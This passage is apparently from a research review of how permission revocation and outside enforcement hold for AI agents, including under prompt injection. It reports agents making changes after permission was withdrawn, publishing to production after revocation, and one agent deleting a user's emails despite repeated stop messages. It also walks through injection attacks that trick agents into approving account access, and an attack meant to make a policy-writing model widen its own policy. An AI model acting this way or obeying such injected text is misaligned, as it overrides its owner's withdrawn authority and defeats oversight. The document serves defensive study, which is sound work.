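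| What the owner can observe | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| A service acknowledges her request to cancel | Work that the service has already accepted may finish |
| The agent's program exits | Queued messages and scheduled jobs may run elsewhere |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token | Credentials made from that token may work, and accepted jobs may no longer check it |

In MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to other agents, cancellation is a request. A successful reply does not prove that the underlying work has stopped.

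Zhu and Wang want a stronger result, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant, and quiescence means that this grant can no longer cause new effects at any of the registered services. Other work can continue if it has independent permission. Their protocol has four main steps:

1. A central record marks the grant as retired, so nobody can create more authority from it. The record also fixes the list of services and messages that need checking.
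2. Each service that can produce an effect installs a fence, a rule that rejects later actions based on the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for its remaining carriers. It must end them, move them to a separate valid permission, or record that their actions took effect before the fence.
4. A verifier compares the records. Every message that one service sent must have exactly one recorded outcome at its destination.

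The last step is necessary because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while the message that will save the invoice is still in transit between them.

There is also a delay between retiring the grant and installing the fences. If the accounting site accepts the invoice during that delay, the entry remains, and the protocol requires a receipt so that the owner knows about it. The verifier can declare the grant quiescent even though the owner may still have to delete the invoice.

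#### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with 17 cases on a local system. In seven, a worker process tried to act after cancellation or after the central record had retired its grant.

| Controls in place | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation request only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Grant retired, but no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Grant retired and fence installed | 2 | Rejected in both |
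| The same, after a restart or with a process that held old data | 2 | Rejected in both |

Retiring the grant stopped the creation of new authority, but only the fence stopped work that was already scheduled. The other ten cases covered problems such as unfinished messages, missing evidence and attempts to reopen completed work. All 17 cases produced the expected outcomes, and a separate program that checked the records confirmed each one. That program also rejected 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered.

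The tests did not contact any real service. They confirm that the software follows the protocol in these cases, but not that a bank, mail provider or accounting site could supply the necessary records.

#### Services that cannot prove they have stopped

The verifier can return three results. "Quiescent" means it has all the evidence it needs to conclude that the work has stopped, and "not quiescent" means it has found something still active. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and the verifier cannot treat missing evidence as proof that the work has stopped, however long it waits.

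Zhu and Wang prove that some services must remain indeterminate. If a service offers no reliable way to query its remaining work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt, a verifier cannot tell whether it still has, say, a scheduled invoice or has nothing left to do. The verifier therefore cannot certify that the service has stopped.

A browser agent often works with websites that offer only ordinary pages. If the accounting site provides none of this evidence, the owner can look for the invoice in her accounts and delete it if it is there. If it is missing, the site may still save it later.

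## Do models stop when permission is withdrawn?

If nothing outside the model checks whether permission is still in force, the shop owner has to rely on the model to stop. Suppose she withdraws permission just before the agent clicks "Save" on an invoice. The agent may have no way to find out, or it may have a way but not use it. It may also receive notice of the withdrawal and save the invoice anyway. A timely message would help in the first two cases, but the third requires a check that the agent cannot skip.

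### Silent changes, notices and status tools

Santos-Grueiro also measured what models do without his CommitGate, which checks permission at the moment of a change. He gave five models 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to data on a local service. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held.

When the agent's first request to prepare or write the change returned, the owner withdrew the approval, cancelled the agent's run or altered a fact that the approval depended on. Each task had two versions of this event, so each model had 36 runs under each of three conditions:

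- No signal: nothing told the agent about the event.
- Notice: the result of the preparation step included a factual statement of what had changed.
- Status tool: the agent received no notice but could look up the current status at any time.

The table counts the runs in which the model finished its task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the model used the status tool after the event |
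|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Most of the failures without a signal happen because the agent doesn't know about the event. In 22 of the 36 runs, the event left no trace in anything the agent could read, so even a careful agent that finished the task would have acted without authority. In the other 14, an agent could have noticed the event by rereading the data or waiting for a required step. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in 8 of those 14 runs, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

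GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after permission was withdrawn in almost every run, while Sonnet did so in a third of them. This probably explains most of the gap in unauthorised completions, of which GPT-5.6 Sol had 2 and Sonnet had 22. Sonnet had no unauthorised completions when it received a notice without having to request it.

Gemma and Qwen sometimes continued after a notice. Qwen's total of 15 cases overstates the problem, because in 12 it had sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could reach it. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared matched pairs of runs in which the notice came before any write. Unauthorised completions fell from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs and from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32. The remaining 11 completions are the experiment's best evidence that the models disregarded the notice, though a model that misunderstood it would have produced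 the same result.

Fable's figures have smaller denominators because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs in this study, classing them as cybersecurity requests, a category that also covers harmless security work. The withdrawn permission did not cause the refusals. The API refused 36 per cent of the runs with no event and 38 per cent of those with one, and 65 of the 107 refusals came at the first request. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's results cover a different mix of tasks from the other models' results.

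All the tasks were synthetic, and each model ran each version once per condition. The prompt stated the rule plainly, the notices were truthful, and nobody tried to persuade the models to ignore them. Compliance would probably be less reliable for an agent that reads hostile pages.

Santos-Grueiro repeated the runs with a service that rechecked permission as it wrote, which by design blocked every unauthorised change. In 42 of each model's 108 runs with this service, the model could still finish the task legitimately, for example by renewing an out-of-date fact. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30 of those 42 tasks with proper authority, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9. Fable completed all 29 that its API answered. A refusal by the service therefore did not have to end the work, although Sonnet often failed to find the permitted route.

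### Explicit warnings

In a narrower test by Santos-Grueiro, the model received the result of a validity check before choosing whether to commit or abort an action, which ruled out ignorance as an explanation for failing to stop. The test used 54 artificial tasks, each run once with nothing wrong and four times with a change, such as an expired approval or a cancelled branch of work. The check flagged 215 of the 216 changed runs.

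| Model | Committed despite the warning | Committed when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered runs) | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |

Qwen, by far the smallest model whose size is public, committed almost every action. The others rarely ignored a warning, but the right-hand column makes their restraint less impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 harmless actions because the test did not allow it to check again first. A model that aborts every action will also abort the unauthorised ones. The wording may also have affected the results, since the option to proceed was called "safe_commit".

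### Customer service and coding

Santos-Grueiro next took three customer service tasks from τ-bench: changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order. He added a permission that the account holder could revoke. When the account holder revoked it immediately before the first change to the data, Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs. Qwen, which seldom finished these tasks, made one. Whenever a model checked the permission's status and learned of the revocation, it did not make the change.

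τ-bench's scorer gave full marks to all the unauthorised changes because it checks only the final state of the database. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's τ-bench score whether it stops when permission is withdrawn.

The coding tests were longer. Agents built with OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, fixed two old bugs in a Python library, tested the fix and published it. The release instructions included a command for checking approval and a rule to publish to staging, a separate test environment, if the agent lost approval for production.

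In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, the owner silently revoked production approval after the agent had read it, and the release service did not check the grant. All 12 agents published to production. Their code passed the tests, so the work looked like a success. In 12 further runs, the service checked the grant and rejected the production release. Eleven agents then published to staging and one stopped. None of these 12 agents used the status command before trying to publish. When the revocation was visible, all 12 agents published to staging.

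Qwen and Gemma published something in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps. An agent that fails before the last action has not obeyed a revocation, so counting such runs as compliance would overstate how often weak models comply.

### Revoked rules in an agent's memory

An agent can also lose track of a withdrawn permission between tasks. Long-running agents store facts in a memory system and search it when a new task arrives. If the owner allowed the agent to save invoices without asking and later withdrew that permission, the memory may contain both rules. Many systems mark the old rule as invalid but keep it as a record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether this mark prevents an agent from acting on the old rule.

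One study loaded five memory systems with pairs of contradictory policies in nine scenarios. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and its replacement did not. The test software then searched the memory with an ordinary question and passed only the text of the results, without their marks or dates, to one of nine models, which had to choose a safe or an unsafe action.

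Graphiti, in its normal configuration, and mem0, after the researchers switched off a default filter, both returned the revoked policy with a mark that the application could use to identify it as revoked. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario, and the models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43 per cent). The rate ranged from 15 to 60 per cent between models and did not correspond to their general ability. The models again lacked the necessary information, because the software had a record of which policy was invalid but did not pass it on to them.

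Removing marked records before the model read anything reduced unsafe actions to zero. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts left the rate at 37 per cent, because nothing in the text identified which fact was superseded. A filter that reviewed the model's chosen action left the rate at 18 per cent, even though it had the revoked text for comparison.

The filter works only if the memory system has marked the permission as revoked. When the researchers stated the policy change in ordinary prose and left the memory system to recognise it, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four. Zep, which uses the same engine, recorded it in six but did not show the marks to applications. If an owner tells her agent in conversation that a permission has ended, the permission may therefore remain fully active in the agent's memory.

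#### A guardrail on the wrong question

Shen and colleagues then gave agents tools, including a file reader, a command line and a way to send data out. The tools were decoys that only recorded what the agent tried to do. They tested each defence on nine models in four new scenarios, running each model ten times per scenario, for a total of 360 runs per defence.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent used a dangerous tool | Runs in which a secret got out |
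|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 9 |
| Guardrail on the tools | 62 | 7 |
| Filter on the memory before the agent reads it | 8 | 0 |

The guardrail ran outside the model, but its failure is weak evidence against outside enforcement because it did not check whether the agent still had permission for what it was doing. It enforced a fixed rule about dangerous command-line instructions. It refused a command in 9 runs, and no agent got around those refusals. It failed because the revoked policies encouraged many actions that the rule did not class as dangerous.

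Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem should be contained at the point where the agent reads its memory. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a list of dangerous commands is a poor substitute for a check on current permission. They did not test a tool check that consults a live grant, which SoundGate, DelegateGuard and CommitGate each include in some form. The memory filter would still be useful alongside such a check, because it would keep the model from wasting effort on actions the check would refuse.

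#### The second agent

After each run, the agent saved a note of its decision in the shared memory. A second agent then received an ordinary question about the same operations. In 42 of the 62 runs where the first agent had used a dangerous tool, the second agent repeated the dangerous action. Filtering the second agent's search reduced this to 13 of 62. Some repeats remained because the note was a new record and nothing marked it as revoked.

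How often the next agent acts unsafely depends on how the note enters the memory. In a separate test, the researchers wrote notes of unsafe decisions directly into Graphiti. With the filter on, the next agent still acted unsafely in 255 of 356 runs (72 per cent). When the notes went through Graphiti's usual process for absorbing text, only 22 of 358 remained as active records, and the rate of unsafe action with the filter on was 7.5 per cent.

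Asking another agent to review the decision gave little protection. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, a reviewer that searched the same memory with its own question made the same choice in 341 of 354 runs. Even when the first agent left no note, the reviewer made the same choice in 294 of 360 runs. Both agents had read the same revoked policy, so the second opinion was not independent.

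### What an agent has to remember about its permissions

Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent often replaces its history with a summary. Even an accurate summary of who has access today can omit information the agent needs after the next revocation. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this loss in *ResidualAuth*.

Here are two possible histories of the owner's grants for reading invoices.

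```
History A:  owner --> bookkeeping agent --> invoice reader

History B:  owner --> bookkeeping agent --> invoice reader
            owner ------------------------> invoice reader
```

In both histories, the bookkeeping agent and the invoice reader have access now. If the owner revokes the bookkeeping agent's grant, the reader loses access in history A but keeps it in history B through the second path, as it would under VERA's rule. "Both agents may read invoices" is true of both histories, so nobody could tell from that sentence whether the reader should keep access after the revocation.

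The number of histories that look alike grows quickly. Suppose the owner and N agents form a chain in which each passes the permission to the next. There are

N(N − 1) / 2

possible extra grants that skip part of the chain. Each may exist or not without changing who has access today, but each can matter after some later revocation. The number of histories with the same present access is therefore at least

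2^(N(N − 1) / 2)

and an exact record has to distinguish between all of them. With 3 agents there are 3 possible shortcuts and 8 histories. With 100 agents there are 4,950 shortcuts, so the record needs at least 4,950 bits, or about 620 bytes. That is a trivial amount of storage. The difficulty lies in keeping the right details, because a detail that seems redundant today may decide a case tomorrow.

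Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of such histories that needed opposite answers, and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history and none from an automatic extract of at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text). The two extracts in each pair were identical, so the zero reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning.

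In another test, Qwen and Gemma models wrote their own memory. They received eight events at a time and could keep up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers also gave them an exact ledger of the grants, which fitted within the same limit in every case.

| What the model worked from | Qwen, pairs solved | Gemma, pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ledger | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| Full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
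| Its own memory | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

Some of the memories had lost or garbled a grant, but the model also answered wrongly when its memory was good enough. In the tests with expiring grants, Gemma's memories passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but its answers were right in only 15 of those 30. The models were also told that their memories might have gaps and that the ledger was complete, which may explain part of the difference.

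The researchers also tested enforcement outside the model. In 128 episodes where the software merely carried out Qwen's decisions, Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions, and all eight took effect. In a separate set of 128 episodes with a gate that checked the ledger, it again proposed eight, and none took effect. The gate did not improve Qwen's judgement, and Qwen solved no pairs in either set. The software that runs the gate also still has to keep the exact record that the model would otherwise need.

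### When a user types "stop"

The experiments so far changed a record of permission, but an ordinary user is more likely to type a message. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents partway through 165 tasks on realistic test sites. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks and Mistral Large 3 about 23 per cent. These agents often fail at web tasks anyway, so a failure does not prove that the model ignored the message. The researchers also tested messages that corrected a request or removed details from it, but not an order to stop.

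The clearest first-hand account of an agent that continued after such an order comes from Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". In February 2026 it began deleting them, according to her description in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

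In an explanation Willison quotes, she said the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. If she is right, the agent started deleting because it no longer had that instruction, much as the models in ResidualAuth failed when a summary had dropped the deciding grant.

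Her later messages are harder to explain that way. The screenshots show "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The screenshots do not show whether the model had received her messages before it issued those commands, because the software may have been holding them until the current work finished. Either way, Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

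OpenClaw had a stop control outside the model. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026) quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run. She never sent that word by itself. This made PC Gamer wonder whether the incident was real, and the evidence for it is Yue's own posts and screenshots.

According to its release notes, the next version of OpenClaw adds "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent, with or without exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of Yue's three messages would now stop the agent. But the phrase must still be the whole message, so if a user types "stop, those are the wrong emails", whether the agent stops may still depend on the model.

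## Does enforcement outside the model hold when the model is manipulated?

Suppose the shop owner has withdrawn permission to create invoices, but a hidden instruction in the supplier's email tells the agent to save one anyway. Most of the designs described so far are meant to block the agent from saving the invoice even if the model follows that instruction.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that a revocation holds against a manipulated model depends on four premises.

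1. The model cannot forge a grant. It can ask for a permission, but only other software can create one.
2. Every protected effect passes through the monitor, which is the condition of complete mediation.
3. The monitor checks at the commit point that the grant is still in force.
4. Nothing the model writes can change the policy or the record of grants.

If all four hold, a prompt can change what the agent requests but not what the system accepts. Let x be the text that the agent reads, Pₜ the policy in force at time t, and A(Pₜ) the set of actions that this policy allows. Then, for every possible x,

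accepted(x, t) ⊆ A(Pₜ)

Revocation makes A(Pₜ) smaller. Because x does not affect the right-hand side, no wording on a page can restore what the owner has removed. This argument holds however easily an attacker can fool the model, but it doesn't show that the actions remaining in A(Pₜ) are harmless.

The conclusion fails if any one premise does.

| Premise that fails | Example | What happens to the invoice after the revocation |
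|---|---|---|
| The model cannot forge a grant | The agent has a copy of the owner's cookie, which the site accepts in place of a grant | The agent saves it with the owner's own authority |
| Every effect passes through the monitor | The site also saves invoices over a connection that the monitor does not read | The agent saves it by the unchecked route |
| The monitor checks current permission at the commit point | The site accepts a five-minute token without asking the issuer | The agent can save it until the token expires |
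| Nothing the model writes can change the policy | A language model reads the supplier's email and then widens the policy | The email restores the permission, and the monitor accepts the request |

SoundGate and CommitGate both check permission late, whereas the failed tool guardrail that Shen and colleagues tested never checked it at all.

An attack that changes the monitor's policy can succeed even when the monitor's checks work correctly. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a case in which text hidden in a source file leads an agent to change one of its own settings, which changes the policy. The agent then runs a command that the monitor would have denied under the old setting but correctly allows under the new one.

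### Approvals in a signed-in browser

Hossen ran the test closest to the shop owner's situation. He built agents with the Browser Use framework and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. He gave them tasks on websites where the server treated the agent's browser as the user's signed-in session. The attacker could write text on one page that the agent would read.

In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A short note on the page presented an access approval as a step towards the summary, but approving it would give an outside program lasting access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the page supplied an address for a webhook. A webhook keeps sending an account's events, here billing events, to a registered address.

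Hossen's defence, the authority envelope gate, is a check inside the service. The envelope is the set of grants named in the user's task, and the service receives it before the agent opens any page. For an access approval, the gate compares the outside program and the account with those in the envelope. For a webhook, it compares the address. A summary task includes no grants, so its envelope is empty and the service rejects every approval.

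| What the user's task named | What the page contained | Defence | Runs in which the action went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | The attacker's note | None | 73 of 73 |
| No grant | The attacker's note | Written policy in the agent's prompt | 7 of 10 |
| No grant | The attacker's note | Gate | 0 of 70 |
| No grant | A harmless note | Gate in 73 runs, none in 19 | 0 of 92 |
| The exact grant | A matching request | Gate | 73 of 73 |
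| A different account | A request for the wrong account | Gate | 0 of 13 |

With the gate in place, the agent still sent the forbidden request in all 70 attacked runs. Some agents retried after a refusal, so the service received 103 requests and rejected them all. The note therefore manipulated the models as thoroughly as it had without the gate, so more cautious models cannot explain the result.

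The gate that stopped all 70 attacks let every authorised action through in the control runs, so it was not refusing everything. When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, no agent tried to approve or register anything, so the attacker's note prompted the attempts in the attack runs.

The runs with the wrong account tested how precise the envelope must be. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the page's account instead of the user's in all five of its runs, and the gate rejected each request. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing. An envelope that named only the outside program would have let Haiku's approvals through.

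Haiku's written policy was that page text was untrusted and only the user's task could authorise an approval, but seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded. With the same policy, only one of ten succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties by role, marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and used the usual OAuth terms. A developer who tested the policy only on those pages would have greatly overestimated its strength.

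The attack was less reliable outside the main experiment. On the labelled pages without a defence, GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4. The figure of 73 out of 73 therefore applies to one note in each scenario, not to prompt injection in general.

Hossen also gave the gate favourable conditions. He ran the service himself, with no login or request for a password at the approval step. The service already had the information that an agent was driving the session, and it received the correct envelope directly. An ordinary website would need a way to obtain both. Hossen derived the envelope from the task with a program that recognised two forms of request. A program for free-form requests would make mistakes.

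The envelope stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment shows that a page could not widen the agent's permission. It did not test whether the user could revoke that permission partway through a run. A service that looked up the current envelope for every request could in principle enforce revocation too.

The manipulation also reached the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's final answer listed the approval as a next step for the user, and in two others the agent claimed that the approval had gone through. A user who followed the advice to approve would be acting with her own authority, and a gate that checked only the agent's requests would not stop her. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user.

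*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a different method to separate the model's behaviour from the service's, and its agents call tools instead of clicking on pages. After the model has read the attacker's text, the test replays the model's next request unchanged under four authorisation policies, resetting the service each time, so any difference in outcome must come from the policy. Hossen concludes from the 128 attacked scenarios that the scope of the credential decides whether the action takes place.

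### Withdrawing access between steps

The closest test of revocation comes from coding agents. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies access that remains after the part of the task that needed it is finished. In the main example, an agent adds a timeout option to one file of a program and then has to make a matching change in a second file. It needs access to the second file only until the change works, but a fixed list of permissions would give it access for the whole task.

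The PORTICO monitor starts from a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra ones it may request, the events that end each grant, and the actions it may never take. Each grant goes through four stages.

1. Request: the agent asks for access to the second file. PORTICO looks for a matching rule in the contract and gives no weight to the agent's explanation.
2. Grant: PORTICO creates a handle for that file and that kind of access, marked with an epoch number. The handle appears among the agent's tools at its next turn.
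3. Use: the agent reads or edits the file through the handle, and PORTICO checks each call.
4. Closure: a trusted event ends the grant, such as a successful test that PORTICO itself ran. The handle disappears from the agent's tools, and PORTICO rejects any later attempt to use it.

If the model writes that it has finished, or that a person has approved more access, PORTICO records the claim but does not act on it. This keeps the model's text from changing the policy. A person, such as the shop owner, can also end a grant through an authenticated control.

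Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never closed a grant. Both started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same turns.

| Test | PORTICO | Same system without closure |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agent could read the file again after the grant should have ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scripted agent could write through the old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
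| Live model's attempt to act through the old handle succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The comparison isolates revocation well because the two systems made the same decisions before closure. The live-model test also combined revocation with manipulation. Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle once, PORTICO closed the grant, and the model then received a planted instruction to use the handle again. The six cases covered writing files, changing version control records and sending data over the network.

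The protection comes from rejecting the old handle, and doesn't require hiding it from the model. Another version that showed the model a broad menu of possible actions but checked handles in the same way also blocked all six stale actions. Hiding options reduced the number of forbidden requests from 84 to 67 in one set of tests, but in a smaller set PORTICO received more of them than the version with the broad menu (48 versus 39).

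Closing grants lowered completion rates. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. In a separate set of 42 runs on real software projects, they completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early, and some agents did not ask for it again.

PORTICO's guarantee depends on every tool call passing through PORTICO and on its catalogue correctly describing what each call does. PORTICO handled requests one at a time, so the experiments did not test a revocation arriving during a write. Santos-Grueiro did not test browser tools, where a monitor first has to work out what each click will do.

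### Revocation triggered by software

The shop owner may not notice that her agent has read something hostile, so some designs withdraw access automatically. The simplest rule removes certain tools whenever the agent reads text from an untrusted source, without trying to recognise an attack.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states this rule formally. Let C be the set of tools that the agent may use. The monitor allows a call to tool t only if t is in C. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor applies

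C ← C \ R

where R is a fixed set of tools to revoke. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises email has two tools, Inbox and Fetch, and an email contains an instruction to call Fetch. If R is empty, the monitor allows the call. If R contains Fetch, reading the email removes Fetch from C and the monitor denies the call. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* calls this a fence, and in its stricter form the tools return only in a new session.

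For the invoice job, a fence could remove the tools for sending mail and approving payments as soon as the agent opened the supplier's message. But the agent has to read that untrusted message before it can create the invoice, so removing the invoice tool at the same point would end the job.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead describes a system that revokes access after suspicious behaviour. AgentCap issues a signed token for each tool call it approves. In the banking policy, for example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The policy can also require that a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, appear in trusted information. This rule would block a false account number that came only from the supplier's email, but it would also block the real number unless the owner's records contained it.

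Each agent has a trust score t, which starts at 0.8. By default, the score changes as follows:

after a normal action: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

after an anomaly: t′ = 0.7t

An anomaly can be a request that AgentCap refuses or a completed action that other software labels as abnormal. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second and all access after the third. In tests of 23 settings, this cut-off took between one and ten anomalies.

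The trust score has two weaknesses as a defence against manipulation. It may not fall after a harmful action that the policy allows, because the action may not count as an anomaly. An attacker could also plant text that provokes three refused requests, which would make AgentCap stop the agent's legitimate work.

Suresh and Gao tested the rest of the design in five small scenarios, two of which concerned delegated access.

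| What the scenarios tested | Result with AgentCap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for one task | Issued the 4 that the task needed | Ambient authority gave the agent all 8 |
| Injected instructions | Blocked all 3 malicious calls | Ambient authority allowed all 3 |
| Widening delegated access or reusing it in another session | Rejected all 9 attempts | None reported |
| Forbidden combinations of permissions | Blocked both | None reported |

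In the injection scenario, a token with only a time limit and a cap on calls let through eight calls before it ran out. None of the five scenarios has a user withdraw permission halfway through a task.

The larger tests used two existing collections of attacks on agents that use tools, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. With GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63 to 5.09 per cent on AgentDojo and from 23.24 to 8.63 per cent on InjecAgent. With GPT-5.4, the rates fell to zero, from 33.23 per cent on AgentDojo and 11.95 per cent on InjecAgent. AgentCap applied the same policies to both models, so the zeros partly reflect which actions GPT-5.4 attempted.

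Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o aimed only to make the agent give a misleading answer, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others used a value that the policy did not protect, or one from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The monitor worked as intended in these cases, but the policy had gaps. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and did not adapt the attacks to AgentCap.

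Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested revocation against AI agents whose task was to steal records, so no injection was needed. The defence included a canary credential, a fake key planted to expose anyone who uses it. When an agent used the key, a gateway in front of the records refused all of that agent's requests for 15 minutes.

In the main study, a small model stole the records in all 20 sessions when a real key had leaked. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model stole nothing in 40 sessions, 20 of which also included the fake key. The gateway identified the attacker and revoked its access in 19 of the 20 sessions with the fake key, but this added no measurable protection because closing the leak had already prevented the theft.

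A scripted test on Google Cloud is closer to the shop owner's problem. Ghifiardi gave an attacking program a valid credential, which worked until the program logged in to a decoy server. The gateway then refused the credential at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, a delay measured only once. Meanwhile, another program completed all 100 of its requests. In a later run with several agents, three lost access and the gateway denied all 58 of their further requests.

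In another run, the automatic trigger also mistakenly revoked a legitimate agent's access. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but tried the fake one. A person would have little reason to touch a key that looks leaked, but an agent may try it because it looks useful. Ghifiardi therefore recommends making revocation temporary.

### Defences that judge the text

Other defences are designed to recognise malicious text or make the model ignore it. Adaptive attacks, which change after each attempt, are a harder test of these defences than static attacks.

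*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that use reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks broke twelve published defences. Most were originally reported to stop nearly every attack, but most then failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

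Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated a cheaper attack. A language model writes an injection, learns only how often it succeeded, and revises it over six rounds. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses. These are results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for injected instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% |
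| DataFilter | A language model cleans the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier looks for injected instructions | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Software limits the agent's planned actions, and a language model judges instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's score of zero on static attacks was a poor predictor of its performance against an attacker who could try again. DRIFT, which restricts actions as well as judging text, did better against such an attacker. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, limited the adaptive attack to a 7.7 per cent success rate.

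The difference was larger when users left more decisions to the agent. The adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 54.2 per cent when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said. An attacker can make an instruction look like an ordinary item on a to-do list, so a filter has nothing suspicious to find. Against Progent and DRIFT, the attack's success rate was at most 11 per cent for every type of task, because their policies often let the agent only read during open-ended tasks.

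Both kinds of defence can block legitimate work. Agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by between a quarter and a half with PIGuard or ProtectAI. It fell by 18 percentage points with DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, and by at most 7 points with Progent on any model.

Repeating an attack helps the attacker much more when the defence depends on a model than when a monitor checks requests against a fixed policy. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on coding agents using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. The attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. A monitor with a fixed policy returns the same result each time it checks the same request, as Hossen's gate did for all 103 requests.

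### Attacks on the monitor itself

A policy gives consistent answers only while it stays the same. In its default configuration, Progent lets a language model revise the policy during a task, using the results of earlier tool calls. An attacker who can influence those results may be able to influence the policy, which would break the fourth premise. Narisetty and colleagues targeted this revision step in their attack on Progent.

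Their injection presented a malicious action as a harmless step the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to widen the policy to allow it. They ran the experiment three times on part of AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
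| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack on the policy writer | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but this is weak evidence that the policy writer is safe. The disguise may have made the injection less forceful, so the agent itself followed it less often. The researchers tried only one template against one small model, and in one of the three applications no attack succeeded even without a defence. They work for a company that builds tools of this kind, and describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

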